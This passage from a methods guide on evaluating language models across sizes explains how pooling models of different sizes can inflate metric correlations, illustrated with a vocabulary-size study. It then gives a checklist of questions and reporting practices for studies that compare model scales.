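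A steady trend across many sizes is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that size is the cause. In Pythia, tokens per parameter fall with every increase in size, so either factor could explain the trend. A real trend can also include small reversals. If the scores of two neighbouring sizes are out of order by less than the variation between seeds, a slope with a confidence interval is a fairer summary than a strict test of order.

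### Why pooling sizes misleads

Researchers often support a new metric by showing that it correlates with an established one. If they pool models of different sizes, the correlation may only show that both metrics change with size.

Suppose three small models score 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 on one metric and 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0 on another, and three large models score exactly 1 point lower on both. The two metrics rank the models within each size in opposite orders, with a correlation of −1, but their correlation across all six models is 0.95.

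Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, found a real case in research on vocabulary size, the number of different tokens a model can use. A 2024 study by Tao and colleagues had proposed a loss that subtracts what a model could achieve from the frequency of each token alone. Their main evidence for it was a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, a standard measure of prediction. The 56 training runs varied in vocabulary size, but they also ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters (not counting the vocabulary). Schaeffer and Koyejo read the points off the published plot and separated them by model size:

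| Runs compared | Correlation between the two metrics |
|---|---|
| All 56 together | 0.989 |
| Within one model size | −0.61 to 0.48, depending on the size |
| All 56, after subtracting each size's average from both metrics | 0.057 |

Larger models do better on both metrics, which produces nearly all of the pooled correlation. But the new loss was meant to compare vocabularies at a fixed model size, where the two metrics barely agree.

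A low correlation within one model size isn't conclusive by itself. Each size has only a few runs, and changing the vocabulary moves the scores much less than changing the model does, so noise affects the correlation more. The two metrics disagree more clearly about which vocabulary size is best. For every model size, bits per character was best at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, while the new loss was best at a smaller one, between 10,240 and 48,128.

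Subtracting each size's average is a quick check for any pair of metrics. The same check works for other variables that drive both scores. In the word-statistics study, training time may drive both, so comparing models at the same training step would be a stronger test. Differences between model families can also mislead. Within each family that Oh and Schuler tested in 2022, the models with lower perplexity fit reading times worse. But the two smallest OPT models generally had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of similar size and also fit reading times better.

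### Questions for a disagreement between sizes

Questions 1 to 4 cover whether a measurement fault could explain why a metric's results differ between small and large models, 5 to 7 cover whether size is the cause, and 8 and 9 cover how far the finding extends.

1. Is the difference larger than the variation at a single size, across training seeds, test items, sampled answers and prompts? If not, there may be nothing to explain.
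2. Does any model score near the floor or ceiling? If so, switch to a more gradual score or a task of suitable difficulty.
3. What would the metric give at each size if there were nothing to find? If this null baseline changes with width, depth or the number of parts searched, correct for it and compare again.
4. Do the settings suit every size equally well? Test a range of layers, steering strengths, dictionary sizes or label counts on each model.
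5. What else differs between the models? Check the training data, tokens per parameter, learning rate, attention design and post-training, then repeat the comparison in a suite that holds more of them fixed.
6. Does the trend appear within each family, across at least five sizes? A trend that appears only after pooling families may come from differences between them.
7. Does the difference remain between models of equal ability? An earlier checkpoint of the large model can sometimes match the small one.
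8. Which items produce the difference? The rare-word explanation came from examining errors word by word, which an average score would have hidden.
9. Does the result hold on other data and with another measure of the same property? A single Chinese dataset would have supported whichever trend it happened to show.

### What a study should report

- The score at every size, with a confidence interval and the number of training seeds, as well as any fitted slope.
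- Each model's parameter count with and without embeddings, its width and depth, its number of training tokens and the checkpoint used.
- The null baseline, floor and ceiling at each size.
- The layer, prompt, sampling settings and other choices for each model, and the data used to make those choices.
- Results for each family and each size before any pooling, along with every model left out and the reason.
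- Scores for individual items, so that others can run paired tests and find out where the difference comes from.
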